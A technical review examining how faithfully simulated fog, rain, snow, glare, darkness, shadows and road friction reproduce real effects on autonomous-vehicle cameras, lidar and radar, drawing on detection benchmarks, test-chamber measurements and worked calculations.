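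Radar is less sensitive to weather than cameras and lidar. Automotive radar at 77 gigahertz has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so fog hardly weakens it. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier experiments that rain generally affects radar less than the other two sensors, but that drops can still weaken the signal and produce false echoes. A simulator that leaves radar data unchanged is therefore nearly correct in fog but overstates radar's performance in heavy rain.

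### Detection scores in real and simulated weather

To compare simulated weather with real weather, Wang and colleagues drove a car with a camera, a lidar and two radars for about 700 kilometres in and around Beijing between December 2023 and January 2024. They labelled the objects in 10,117 frames, some clean, some recorded in real snow and fog, and some clean with weather added by software. They trained detectors on the clean data and tested them on the rest. The table shows the detectors' scores for detecting cars (higher is better). The ranges cover the different simulation tools.

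| Sensor | Condition | Real weather | Simulated weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Light snow | 25.2 | 21.8–31.4 |
| Camera | Moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4–22.4 |
| Camera | Fog | 7.9 | 22.7–30.6 |
| Lidar | Light snow | 54.1 | 15.1–33.2 |
| Lidar | Moderate snow | 58.2 | 18.6–33.2 |
| Lidar | Fog | 37.6 | 24.4 |
| Radar (Arbe) | Light snow | 32.6 | 14.0–29.4 |
| Radar (Arbe) | Moderate snow | 44.1 | 13.8–28.9 |
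| Radar (Arbe) | Fog | 9.0 | 28.6 |

*The camera ranges leave out Robo3D, whose score was the same in every condition and which therefore probably did not alter the images.*

The simulated and real fog frames come from different drives, and the radar results suggest that this difference matters a great deal. Fog should hardly affect radar, yet the radar detector scored only 9.0 in real fog, probably because the cars on those drives were harder to detect for other reasons, such as distance. The camera and lidar results are therefore weak evidence that simulated fog is far too mild for the camera and too harsh for the lidar. If it is, a car that combines the two sensors would rely on its camera in simulation and on its lidar in reality.

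Scores of 38.8 for the camera, 33.2 for the lidar and 28.9 for the Arbe radar recur across several simulated conditions, so they are probably the results for unaltered data. If so, the lidar detector did better in real snow than on the clean drives, and better in moderate snow than in light snow. Snow does not improve lidar, so differences between the drives must have outweighed its effect. In real fog, the camera's score was a fifth of its probable clean score and the radar's was about a third, so differences between the drives could also explain much of the camera's drop.

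The match also depends on how the detector was trained. Wang and colleagues trained a second version of the camera detector on real bad-weather data. It scored 21.5 in real fog and between 18.9 and 20.0 in simulated fog from the three tools that altered the images. The same simulated fog that seemed much too mild for the first detector was slightly too harsh for the second. A tester therefore cannot validate a fog simulator with one detector and rely on it for all others.

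Wang and colleagues call a simulation good if its score is within 30 per cent of the real one. The best camera simulation of light snow meets that standard, scoring 23.1 against the real 25.2. However, the simulated and real scores come from different drives, so a filter that is too weak may still give the right score if the clear scenes are harder to begin with. A stricter test would record the same scene with and without real fog, add simulated fog to the clear version, and compare the two foggy versions.

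### Why correlated scores are not enough

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models that do well on filtered images also do well in real bad weather. The researchers tested semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image as road, car, person and so on. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in clear weather. The researchers applied the 15 common corruptions to other Cityscapes images at the middle of five severity levels. For real conditions, they used ACDC, a set of driving images taken in fog, rain and snow, and at night.

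Each model's score was its mean intersection over union. For each class, such as "car", this is the area where the prediction and the correct label overlap, divided by the total area that either covers. The results are then averaged over all classes. Across models, the average score on all 15 filters had a correlation of 0.76 with the score on ACDC, but the results for individual conditions varied widely.

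| Image filter | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The square of the correlation between two sets of scores is the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for in a straight-line fit. Models' scores with the snow filter account for about 75 per cent of the variation in their scores in real snow, but their scores with the fog filter account for only 12 per cent in real fog. Scores with the brightness filter account for 7 per cent of the variation at night, which is unsurprising because the filter makes images lighter instead of darker. The set contains no rain filter, so the study provides no evidence about one.

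Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the strong average correlation that the filters are a reliable proxy for comparing models. This is reasonable, since some models are better in most conditions and an average over many filters can reveal this. But the average correlation does not show that the fog filter is a good substitute for real fog. The frost filter, which lays a semi-transparent picture of frost over the image, predicted the results in real fog better than the fog filter did.

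The average also depends on which filters go into it. *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) sorted 40 filters into six groups with similar effects on image classifiers. It then built thousands of test sets from these groups and compared 21 models' results on them with the same models' results on unusual real images, such as objects photographed from odd angles. With six filters in each set, the average correlation for one collection of new photographs rose from 0.69 when the filters came from two groups to 0.75 when they came from all six. None of the real test sets was about weather, but the result suggests that a strong average may come more from the variety of the filters than from the realism of any one of them.

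Even a perfect correlation would not show that a filter makes a model miss the same objects as real weather does. Suppose three detectors miss 10, 20 and 30 of 100 pedestrians in real fog, and the same numbers in filtered images of those 100 pedestrians. The correlation is 1, but the detectors may miss the most distant pedestrians in real fog and, under a uniform filter, those in grey coats, including some right in front of the car. The correlation would also be 1 if each detector missed 20 more pedestrians in real fog than under the filter, but the filter would then seriously understate the danger.

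An adversarial test keeps the driving software fixed and searches for weather that makes it fail, so the simulator has to rank weather conditions correctly for a single system. A correlation across models instead tests whether the filters rank different systems correctly. Agnihotri and colleagues could not compare individual missed objects, because their real and filtered images show different scenes.

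### Whether training on simulated weather helps in real weather

If simulated fog changes images in the same way as real fog, a detector trained on it should improve in real fog. Mohamed and Huang tested this with 270,000 clear daytime images from the Waymo Open Dataset. They trained one set of detectors on the clear images, another on the same images with simulated fog at 150 metres' visibility, and a third with simulated fog at visibilities between 50 and 300 metres. In simulated fog, the detectors trained on clear images did noticeably worse than the others. Mohamed and Huang then tested all three sets on 1,140 images of real fog from another dataset, Seeing Through Fog.

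| Training images | Score in real fog (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Clear | 0.0653 |
| Simulated fog, one density | 0.0630 |
| Simulated fog, five densities | 0.0590 |

The advantage of training on simulated fog disappeared, and the detectors trained on clear images scored slightly higher. But all three scores are very low. The detectors were trained on one dataset and tested on another, with different cameras and places, and this change probably lowered the scores more than the fog did. The experiment therefore does not support training on simulated fog, but it also does not show that the fog caused the failure.

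The researchers next trained detectors on simulated fog before training them on real fog. Detectors trained only on real fog scored 0.255. With the standard settings, those trained first on Clear2Fog images scored lower, between 0.245 and 0.249. When the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold, so that the detectors changed more with each batch of real images, the scores rose to 0.257 and 0.261. The best score, 0.267, came from training first on an older fog dataset, Multifog KITTI. These gains are small, and the higher learning rate may account for part of them, because the detectors trained only on real fog used the standard rate.

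The older dataset did well even though its fog looks less realistic. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of foggy images, one from each source and with the same visibility, and asked which looked more real. The participants chose Clear2Fog in 93 per cent of 440 comparisons. Yet when the researchers trained detectors on KITTI images with fog from each source, using the same distance estimates, the scores in real fog did not differ significantly. People notice an unnatural blue tint or a clear patch of sky, but these flaws may not affect car detection. Fog that looks realistic can also have flaws that do affect detection, so a tester should not approve a fog simulator just because its images look right.

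Anand and colleagues tried to make simulated lidar data more realistic by combining a physical model of rain and snow with a neural network. The physical model added false points and removed points that a real sensor would lose. The network then adjusted the intensity of each return to resemble real recordings, with a penalty for departing from the formula exp(−2α*R*). They trained a detector on different mixtures of data and tested it on 2,500 frames recorded in Canadian snow.

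| Training data | Score for cars (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| 4,000 simulated frames, physics only | 4.1 |
| 4,000 simulated frames, adjusted intensity | 6.0 |
| 2,000 real frames | 29.6 |
| 2,000 real + 2,000 simulated, physics only | 30.4 |
| 2,000 real + 2,000 simulated, adjusted intensity | 37.7 |
| 4,000 real frames | 45.2 |

Adding physics-only frames to the real ones had almost no effect, while adding adjusted frames raised the score by about 8 points. This is fairly good evidence that the intensity of returns matters and that the physical model alone doesn't simulate it accurately. The adjusted data were still a poor substitute for real data, perhaps partly because the simulated streets and vehicles differ from the Canadian ones.

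The evidence for rain is weaker. Anand and colleagues had no labelled recordings in real rain, so they tested the detector on KITTI data with simulated rain. The test shows only that one simulation prepares a detector for another. They also report that the adjusted intensities have a distribution far closer to reality than the physics-only ones. But they measured the adjusted version by converting real recordings to match others from the same dataset, and the physics-only version by comparing an artificial city with a real one. The second task is much harder, so the results do not show how much the adjustment helped.

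### Several kinds of weather at once

On real roads, fog, rain and darkness often occur together. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines such combinations by editing 7,481 KITTI images. It varies fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, each in nine steps from none to full strength. At full strength, the fog has a β of 0.06 per metre, as in the worked example above. The scenes and vehicles stay the same, so any change in the results comes from the edits. This avoids the main weakness of S2R-Bench.

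They ran three detectors on the edited images and required each to reach an F1 score of 0.65. F1 combines missed and false detections:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of vehicles found, *FP* the number of false detections and *FN* the number of vehicles missed.

Detectors failed more often when weather factors were combined. When three detectors were each tested against five factors, one factor at a time, they met the requirement at every strength in 10 of 15 cases. With two factors at once, they did so in 8 of 27 cases, and with three, in 2 of 21. A test programme that tries fog, rain and darkness separately can therefore miss most of the conditions in which a detector fails.

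The detectors also failed in different conditions from one another. In clear weather, YOLO11s had the highest score, 0.78, and RT-DETR-L the lowest, 0.70. With fog at half strength and the lowest light, only YOLO11s failed, with a score of 0.643. The pass-or-fail result differed between detectors in 62.5 per cent of all 4,201 combinations. Predictions of where a detector would fail were wrong about 34.5 per cent of the time when based on another detector's results, compared with 1 per cent when based on its own.

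The search program ALONSO reduces the number of such tests needed. A grid of three factors with nine steps each has 729 settings. After each test, ALONSO estimates the score at every untested setting, then tests the one it expects to help most in determining which settings pass. It needed about 69 tests on average to map the boundary between pass and fail, and it met its accuracy target in 188 of 190 runs. It missed one of six failing settings in one of the other runs and one of thirteen in the other, so the search can still miss a small region of failure.

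The image edits limit how accurate the map can be. They change single camera images, so they do not show how long a vehicle stays hidden as a car approaches, and they do not affect lidar or radar. Li and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the boundaries hold for natural weather on a new route. For a new image from the same drive, they could predict the verdict in 78 per cent of weather settings before running any test on it and in 82 per cent after four tests, so the boundary varies between views even when the simulated weather is identical.

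### Artificial rain and fog at test facilities

Testers can also expose real sensors to artificial fog and rain. Cerema's PAVIN platform in France produces both in an enclosed space, and the CARISSMA centre in Germany has an outdoor rain system. Because real drops scatter the light, testers don't have to model the scattering or the sensor. But sprayed water can differ from natural rain in amount, drop size and position.

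Test reports usually describe artificial rain by its nominal intensity in millimetres per hour. Xia and colleagues cite measurements by the European ROADVIEW project that show how much the actual rainfall can differ from this figure. At CARISSMA, settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced average rainfall of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. At PAVIN, a setting of 17 mm/h produced 19 mm/h, and a setting of 175 mm/h produced 139 mm/h.

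Even a correct average is not enough, because the same amount of water can weaken light by different amounts. For drops of diameter *D* that fall at speed *v*, the rainfall is proportional to *D*³*v* and the area that blocks light to *D*². Each drop blocks or deflects about twice as much light as its cross-section suggests, so the loss rate for a rainfall *r* is

α = 3*r* / (*Dv*).

Rain that measures 10 mm/h on a gauge can weaken a lidar return by different amounts, depending on the size and speed of the drops. If all the drops are 1 millimetre wide and fall at 4 metres per second, as natural drops of that size do, a return from 30 metres keeps about 88 per cent of its strength. If the drops are half as wide and fall half as fast, the extinction coefficient α is four times as high and the return keeps only 61 per cent.

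Xia and colleagues describe an experiment by Montalban and coauthors in which a lidar recorded fewer points on a target as the nominal rainfall rate rose, but the number increased again at 120 mm/h. Montalban and coauthors attributed the increase to a change of nozzles, which altered the size and spread of the drops. A tester who looked only at the nominal rates might conclude that the heaviest rain was safer than moderate rain.

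Rainfall can also vary from place to place under the nozzles, and a sensor's line of sight passes through many of these places. Xia and colleagues therefore describe the rain along that line by an equivalent rainfall, which they calculate in four steps.

1. An instrument at each point along the path measures the local rainfall *R*ᵢ and counts the drops by size and falling speed.
2. A program compares these counts with natural rain of similar intensity, using a library of more than 10,000 one-minute samples collected over a year in Zhengzhou, China. It gives each point a realism score *w*ᵢ, where a higher score means a closer match.
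3. The equivalent rainfall is the average along the path, weighted by realism: *R*ₑ = Σ*w*ᵢ*R*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ.
4. The program calculates a margin of error from how much the rainfall varies along the path. It widens the margin if the drops are unrealistic, or if a lidar's view of a dummy 20 metres away falls outside the range that researchers recorded in natural rain.

Xia and colleagues applied the method to an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long, with 45 measuring points. They kept the rain system on one setting, nominally drizzle, and compared six parallel paths. Five of the paths followed rows of measuring points. They estimated the values for the sixth from its neighbours.

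| Path | Average rainfall (mm/h) | Equivalent rainfall (mm/h) | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.4 ± 1.0 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.8 | 13.2 ± 1.8 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.2 | 13.0 ± 1.6 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.5 ± 0.3 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.4 | 5.5 ± 0.9 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.3 ± 0.3 | 0.46 |

Moving the sensor's line of sight sideways by less than 2.4 metres could more than double the equivalent rainfall without any change to the controls. The paths with the most water had the least realistic drops. In parts of the area, the nozzles produced far more small, slow drops than natural rain of the same intensity would contain. Xia and colleagues recommend paths IV and VI, which had steady rainfall and moderately realistic drops and gave lidar readings closer to those in natural rain. Path V had the most realistic drops, but the lidar recorded more points on the dummy than it would in natural rain.

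The weighting in the third step is open to question because it gives unrealistic parts of the path less influence on the result, even though the laser beam still passes through them. If those parts contain many fine drops, they may weaken the beam more than the rest of the path does. A more direct measure would be the natural rainfall that produces the same sensor reading, but the method uses sensor readings only to widen the margin of error. The measured area was also only 7.2 metres long, while the dummy stood 20 metres from the lidar. The library of natural rain stops at 20 mm/h, but testers often run these facilities at 50 or 100 mm/h.

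Fog chambers have similar limits, which can also affect simulation models based on chamber data. According to Mohamed and Huang, one widely cited lidar fog model, by Bijelic and coauthors, was built to reproduce measurements from a chamber 30 metres long. Using it to predict what a lidar detects at 80 metres in natural fog means extrapolating from artificial fog at less than half that distance.

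## Sunlight, darkness and shadows

Glare and darkness are harder to add to an image than fog, because their effects depend on the camera as much as on the scene. A low sun may hide a pedestrian from one camera but not from another on the same car. At night, the lens determines how far light from oncoming headlights spreads across the image, and the sensor determines how much noise obscures a pedestrian in a dark coat. A simulator therefore needs to model the camera as well as the light.

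### From light source to pixel

Simulating a camera image starts with radiance, the amount of light each surface sends towards the camera. The lens focuses most of this light, but dust, scratches and the edges of the aperture scatter a little of it across the image as lens flare. During the exposure, each pixel turns light into electrons and stores them. Once a pixel is full, or saturated, more light does not change its value. Reading out the stored charge adds noise. The camera's processor then reconstructs the colours, suppresses some of the noise and compresses the range of brightness.

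In a simple model, a pixel collects *T*(*L* + *F*) electrons on average, where *L* is the light from the scene, *F* is the flare and *T* grows with the exposure time. The actual number *n* varies randomly, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average. If the pixel can hold *N* electrons and the readout noise is *r*, the recorded value is

*y* = (*n* + *r*) / *N*, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

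The camera then applies a curve, roughly *y*^(1/2.2), which lightens the dark areas. *SpaceDG* (2026), a benchmark of degraded images, follows this order. It changes the amount of light, adds noise, clips the result at the sensor's limit and then applies the curve. Many filters instead change the finished image, where doubling a pixel value corresponds to about 4.6 times as much light. No filter can restore detail that the camera has already clipped.

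*ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2025) simulates night driving, from the radiance of the scene to the camera's pixel values. In such scenes, lamps can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark areas next to them, and a pixel in a dark area catches only a few dozen photons in a sixtieth of a second. Most sensors cannot record both the lamps and the dark areas in a single exposure.

### A pedestrian beside a low sun

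Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat stands in front of a lighter wall, with the sun behind the camera. The coat has a value of 0.10 and the wall 0.30, on a scale where 1 is the highest value the sensor can record and values are proportional to light because the camera has not yet applied its tone curve. The contrast between them, their difference divided by their sum, is 0.50.

A brightness filter multiplies the pixel values of the pedestrian and the background by the same factor. *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025) imitates over-exposure this way, with a factor of up to four. A real low sun beside the pedestrian instead adds flare to both values, and the sensor clips any value above the maximum of 1.

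| Condition | Coat | Wall | Difference | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun behind the camera | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Brightness filter, factor 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Low sun, flare of 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Low sun, flare of 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Low sun, flare of 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Flare of 1.0, a tenth of the exposure | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

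*Illustrative values, without noise.*

The filter leaves a grey figure on a white wall, which a detector may find as easily as before. Flare of 1.0 removes the pedestrian from the image, and later processing cannot recover the figure because its pixels have the same value as the wall's. A filter with a factor of ten would also turn the coat white, but it would whiten everything at least as bright as the coat across the whole image, whereas real flare is strongest near the sun.

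A program cannot work out the right amount of flare from an ordinary photograph, because the photograph records anything brighter than the sensor's limit as 1. Suppose the sun is 50,000 times as bright as that limit, and the lens scatters one part in 50,000 of its light onto the pedestrian. The flare is then 1.0, but a program that starts from the photograph would calculate 0.00002. Liu and colleagues raise this objection to methods that paste a ready-made picture of flare onto an image. The result looks plausible, but the strength of the flare need not match the lamp in the image.

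A camera reacts to glare by shortening its exposure. In the last row of the table, this brings both pixels back in range. If a full pixel holds 10,000 electrons, the coat now produces 1,100 and the wall 1,300. The difference is only 200, with a random error of about 49, compared with 2,000 and an error of about 63 in the first row. The shorter exposure also darkens the rest of the image. The signal from a second pedestrian, in deep shade and far from the sun in the image, might drop from 200 electrons to 20.

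A camera's exposure control takes time to adjust to a change in light. According to *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels*, a sudden change of light at a tunnel effectively blinds a camera for one or two frames. A more gradual exposure control can take longer. If the light increases a hundredfold and the control halves the remaining error in each frame, measured in doublings of light, the image is still overexposed by a factor of about 1.8 after three frames. A filter applied to each frame separately does not reproduce this delay. It also allows an adversary to switch between bright and dark frames in a pattern that no exposure control would produce.

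A camera model can also exaggerate glare by leaving out sensor features that protect against it. Some automotive sensors have a large and a small light detector in every pixel. Liu and colleagues simulated a sensor whose small detector was 100 times less sensitive, so it still recorded detail where the large one was saturated. In one night scene, the small detector made a motorcyclist in front of headlamps easier to see. Across the whole dataset, the detection score for people rose only from 0.224 to 0.244, and the score for cars stayed at 0.39. The small detector is still worth modelling in adversarial tests, because they search for the rare scenes in which it matters. Without it, many of the reported failures could be ones that the real sensor would avoid.

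### Darkness, noise and headlamps

Dividing a daytime image's pixel values by 100 does not simulate night accurately either, because the darkened image has too little noise for its brightness. A pixel that collects 1,000 electrons on average varies by about 32, or 3 per cent. With a hundredth of the light, it collects 10 and varies by about 3, or 32 per cent, before readout noise is added. Dividing the daytime image by 100 also divides its noise by 100, so the variation stays at 3 per cent.

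In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) tested how much realistic noise in simulated darkness matters to a person detector. They darkened photographs by randomly removing electrons in the raw sensor data, before the camera's processing, so that the images had the right amount of noise. They then compared images of people in real low light with images of similar-sized people darkened to the same level. Each of three runs used 500 people per group. On the main detection score, the detector did about equally well on the real and simulated images. Its results on evenly dimmed images were further from those on real ones, and the difference in the main score exceeded the margin of error.

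The darkened images also revealed a failure that the real ones did not. The detector's score hardly changed with the light level in the real test set, but fewer than 100 of the set's 9,650 images of people averaged under 100 electrons per pixel. When Pais and colleagues gradually darkened images of 500 well-lit people, the score fell from 30 per cent at 1,000 electrons per pixel to 10 per cent or less at 10. Below 3.5 electrons, the detector found no one. They kept the sensor's amplification fixed in this test, whereas a real camera would normally raise it in the dark.

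This is good evidence that the method reproduces the noise accurately, at least for the still camera that took the photographs. It is weaker evidence about night driving, because a darkened daytime photograph keeps its daytime shadows and contains no headlamp beams.

In very weak light, image noise comes from the sensor itself as well as from the random arrival of photons. *A 3D Simulator for Passive SPAD Imaging* (2026) models a sensor that counts single photons and also registers false counts in complete darkness. Software trained on simulated images was more accurate on real ones when the simulation included the sensor's own noise as well as photon noise. The gain was 11, 28 and 56 percentage points at three successively darker light levels. Most car cameras use a different kind of sensor, so these figures do not apply to them. But every sensor adds its own noise, and a night simulation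 that leaves it out will probably be too easy a test for the detection software.

Dark scenes also need longer exposures, which blur anything that moves. A photograph taken by day and darkened afterwards lacks this blur. A pedestrian crossing at 1.5 metres per second, 17 metres from a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 52-degree view, moves about one pixel during a 5-millisecond exposure. During a 40-millisecond exposure, the pedestrian moves about seven pixels, more than a third of the width of a leg.

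A filter also misses how the light from a car's headlamps changes with distance. The light reaching a pedestrian falls with the square of the distance, so it is about four times as strong at 17 metres as at 35. A full 3D simulation can reproduce this. *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026), for example, creates night scenes in CARLA by lowering the sun and, in the darkest scenes, switching off the street lamps. The result depends on how the simulator models each lamp. Liu and colleagues point out that simulators sometimes treat a headlamp as a single point, which lights the road but is invisible to the camera. They gave each lamp a visible surface and an adjustable beam.

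Raindrops make night glare worse. Engineers in Japan's Driving Intelligence Validation Platform (DIVP) studied water drops on cameras mounted outside the car. According to the DIVP Consortium's results report for the 2024 fiscal year, *2024年度成果報告* (2025), drops only about a millimetre wide distorted the image, and at night the surrounding lights made even small drops a serious problem. The engineers could not obtain the lens specifications for a physics-based model, so they built one that imitates how the drops look. They had not yet compared it with real recordings.

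### Camera models compared with real cameras

Tests that use CARLA's default camera can give false confidence in a detector, even without glare, because the images are too easy. In *Validating Camera Sensor Models for Virtual Testing of Vision Systems*, Ulreich, Funk Drechsler and colleagues (2026) photographed standard test charts with a real camera and built a precise digital copy of a driving scene. They placed a pedestrian dummy at distances from 5 to 100 metres and ran the same detector on real and simulated images. The detector was more confident with CARLA's default camera than with the real one. An adjusted camera model brought the simulation closer to reality and reduced the error in the curve that relates scene brightness to pixel value by 85 per cent on the paper's measure. The charts measure sharpness and response to brightness, so the adjusted model would need a separate check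 for lens flare.

Lens blur is another omission. *SOLAS* (2025) adds the blur of a real lens design to simulated fisheye images, so sharpness varies across each image. Its optical calculations closely matched those of a commercial lens-design program. This confirms the calculations, but a manufactured lens can differ from its design.

DIVP has done some of the most extensive work on camera models. The consortium, which includes 12 organisations from industry and academia according to SIP-adus' *Safety Assurance*, simulates light from its source to the sensor using measured properties of paint, asphalt and other materials. *VIVID* (Aust, Amano and colleagues, 2023) describes how DIVP checks its camera model in three steps. Engineers first compare the simulated and real brightness of a known lamp. They then add daylight and reflections from the road on a test track. Finally, they test on a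 public road whether the simulation reproduces a known failure, such as the camera not recognising a traffic light against the sun.

Simulated and real brightness agreed to within about 20 per cent. Repeated measurements with a real vehicle also varied by 20 per cent, and Aust and colleagues conclude that closer agreement is not a realistic expectation. That is reasonable for a single image, but random variation averages out over many measurements, so repeated tests could still reveal a simulator that is consistently 15 per cent too bright.

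A 20 per cent error in brightness matters little in ordinary daylight, but near saturation it can change the test result. In the example above, a flare of 0.8 leaves the coat at 0.90, just distinguishable from the white wall. If the simulated image is 20 per cent too bright, the coat is clipped as well and the pedestrian can no longer be distinguished from the wall.

In the test against the sun, the traffic light was unrecognisable in both the real and the simulated image. This is encouraging, but a simulator that exaggerated glare would also pass. A stronger check would test whether the simulated camera also recognises traffic lights that the real camera can only just recognise. DIVP has also recreated real accidents, including one at a junction where glare hid a crossing vehicle and a fatal night-time collision with a cyclist (DIVP Consortium, 2025). These reconstructions have the same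 limit, because the engineers already knew which failure the simulation had to produce.

Liu and colleagues compared their night simulation with real photographs only by eye, explaining that it is impractical to measure the radiance of a real, moving night scene point by point. They photographed traffic with a phone at several exposure times and simulated a similar scene with a model of the same phone. In both sets of images, longer exposures first made a rider easier to see, then hid part of the rider behind spreading headlamp flare.

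Detailed light simulation is also slow. DIVP needed about 21 hours to simulate 30 seconds of driving with 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, on three computers with ten graphics processors. At that speed, an adversary that needs 1,000 such runs would take about two and a half years. DIVP therefore uses the detailed simulation to build a simpler model of perception, much as Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues did for a lidar detector, and runs its faster closed-loop tests with that model. An adversary searching these tests will find only the glare failures that the simpler model reproduces.

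### How adversaries use light

The simplest adversarial tests change the sun's position, as ANTI-CARLA's search does by setting the time of day, but a physical camera might respond differently from a simulated one to the same sun. The simulation also has to apply the change in sunlight to every sensor. Wang and colleagues note that sunlight reflected from bright surfaces can interfere with the laser pulses that a lidar receives, and DIVP's engineers found that sunlight reflected from snow blinded a lidar in that direction.

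A tester can calculate how likely each position of the sun is, which is not true of most disturbances. In Tokyo, for example, the sun always rises between about 61 and 119 degrees clockwise from north. A search that sets the sun's height and direction separately could place a low sun in the north, where it never appears in Tokyo. At the equinox there, the sun is within 10 degrees of the horizon for about 14 per cent of daylight hours. If cars drive in all directions equally often throughout the day, the low sun is within 10 degrees of straight ahead for about 0.8 per cent of daytime driving. Cloudy days reduce that share, and it may be higher on an east-west commuter road.

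An adversary can also use a differentiable renderer, a program that calculates how each pixel would change if the light changed slightly, to search for the lighting that causes the software's worst errors. In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2019), Hsueh-Ti Derek Liu and coauthors used this method to make image classifiers fail on rendered objects. Many programs that build 3D scenes from photographs assume an ideal pinhole camera and ignore differences in exposure, according to *DiffPhysCam* (2025), which proposes a differentiable camera model that includes these differences. Without such a model, the search may settle on lighting that a real camera would largely correct. If the model also includes saturation, a pixel clipped at maximum brightness does not change when the light changes slightly, so the calculations cannot guide the search in areas where glare has hidden the pedestrian. A search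 that uses only the final score avoids this problem.

Shadows are easier to test physically. In *Shadows Can Be Dangerous* (2022), Yiqi Zhong and coauthors searched for shadow shapes that cause software to misread traffic signs. The shadows caused misreadings on 98 per cent of images from one sign dataset and 90 per cent from another. Real shadows, filmed by a moving camera, did so more than 95 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that the effect also occurs outside simulation. However, the study covers only sign recognition, and a car may also have a map or earlier views of the sign.

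A simulated shadow has to be bluer as well as darker than the sunlit surface around it, because light from the sky still reaches it when direct sunlight is blocked. Its edge also has to be soft, because the sun is about half a degree wide. A branch 5 metres from the road surface, measured along the sun's rays, casts a shadow with a blurred edge about 5 centimetres wide. DIVP has simulated the shadows of street trees on lane lines in Tokyo. *Driving Intelligence Validation Platform for Automated Driving Safety Assurance* (Inoue, 2021) reports that the camera had particular difficulty where the paint was worn. A test that varies shadows and paint wear separately could therefore miss the problem.

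Projected-light attacks work only when the surroundings are dim enough. A projector that spreads 2,000 lumens over one square metre adds 2,000 lux. Full sunlight supplies about 100,000 lux, so the projector adds only 2 per cent, but at dusk it can be brighter than the ambient light. Physical tests fit this calculation. In *SLAP* (2021), Giulio Lovisotto and coauthors projected patterns onto stop signs and caused errors in up to 99 per cent of cases, at various distances and angles, when the ambient light was not bright. A simulation that pastes the pattern onto the sign without accounting for ambient light would predict the same success at noon.

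### Evidence from complete vehicles

Few experiments show how light affects a complete automated vehicle. In the clearest adversarial case, *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Ben Nassi and coauthors projected images of pedestrians and road signs in front of commercial driver-assistance systems. A Tesla treated a projected pedestrian as real and slowed down. The experiment shows that a perception error can make a car brake, but it did not compare the car's response with a simulation of the same scene.

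In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues drove a car with a production camera and radar towards other vehicles on a test track by day and by night. At night the camera detected the targets less often and measured their distance and speed less accurately, while the radar was hardly affected. A simulator should reproduce both results. The researchers recorded only the sensors' output, so the tests do not show whether a car would have braked too late. They did not test sun or headlamp glare, which Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, lets manufacturers assess with data from public roads.

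Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed testing experts at nine companies for *In the Driver's Seat*, and two of the experts named conditions such as lighting and shadows as costly or difficult to reproduce faithfully. Testers can now choose a simulation of night-time noise that researchers have checked against real images. Published checks of simulated glare mostly cover brightness, a few known failures and comparisons by eye, so a glare failure found in simulation still needs to be tested with the actual camera on a real road.

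## Road friction, surface and markings

The road surface affects both a car's sensors and its tyres. For example, a puddle can reflect a street lamp into the camera and then reduce the grip available for braking. Simulators often calculate these effects in separate models, so a tester can change how the road looks without changing its grip, or the reverse.

### Friction and stopping distance

The friction coefficient, μ, is the largest horizontal force that a tyre can exert on the road, divided by the vertical load on the tyre. If all four tyres brake at their limit on a level road, the car slows at μ*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. From a speed *v*, it stops in a distance of

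*v*² / (2μ*g*).

The car's mass does not appear in the formula, because a heavier car also presses harder on the road.

| μ | Stopping distance from 50 km/h | Distance if μ is 0.05 lower | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (dry asphalt) | 12.3 m | 13.1 m | 0.8 m |
| 0.5 | 19.7 m | 21.8 m | 2.2 m |
| 0.3 (packed snow) | 32.8 m | 39.3 m | 6.6 m |
| 0.2 | 49.2 m | 65.5 m | 16.4 m |

*Calculated without reaction time. The surfaces are typical examples.*

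An error of 0.05 in a simulator's friction coefficient (μ) changes the calculated stopping distance by less than a metre on dry asphalt but by more than six metres on packed snow, so a check on a dry test track would hardly reveal it. A downhill slope of 5 per cent has almost the same effect as lowering μ by 0.05, so simulating a sloping road as flat can also cause serious errors in winter.

In the crossing described at the start, the car needs about 17 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, which requires a μ of at least 0.61. At a μ of 0.3 it needs 29 of its 35 metres and has to detect the pedestrian within the first half-second. At 0.2 it needs 41 metres and cannot stop in time even with perfect sensors. A collision at that μ is still a useful finding, but the fault is in the approach speed rather than in pedestrian detection.

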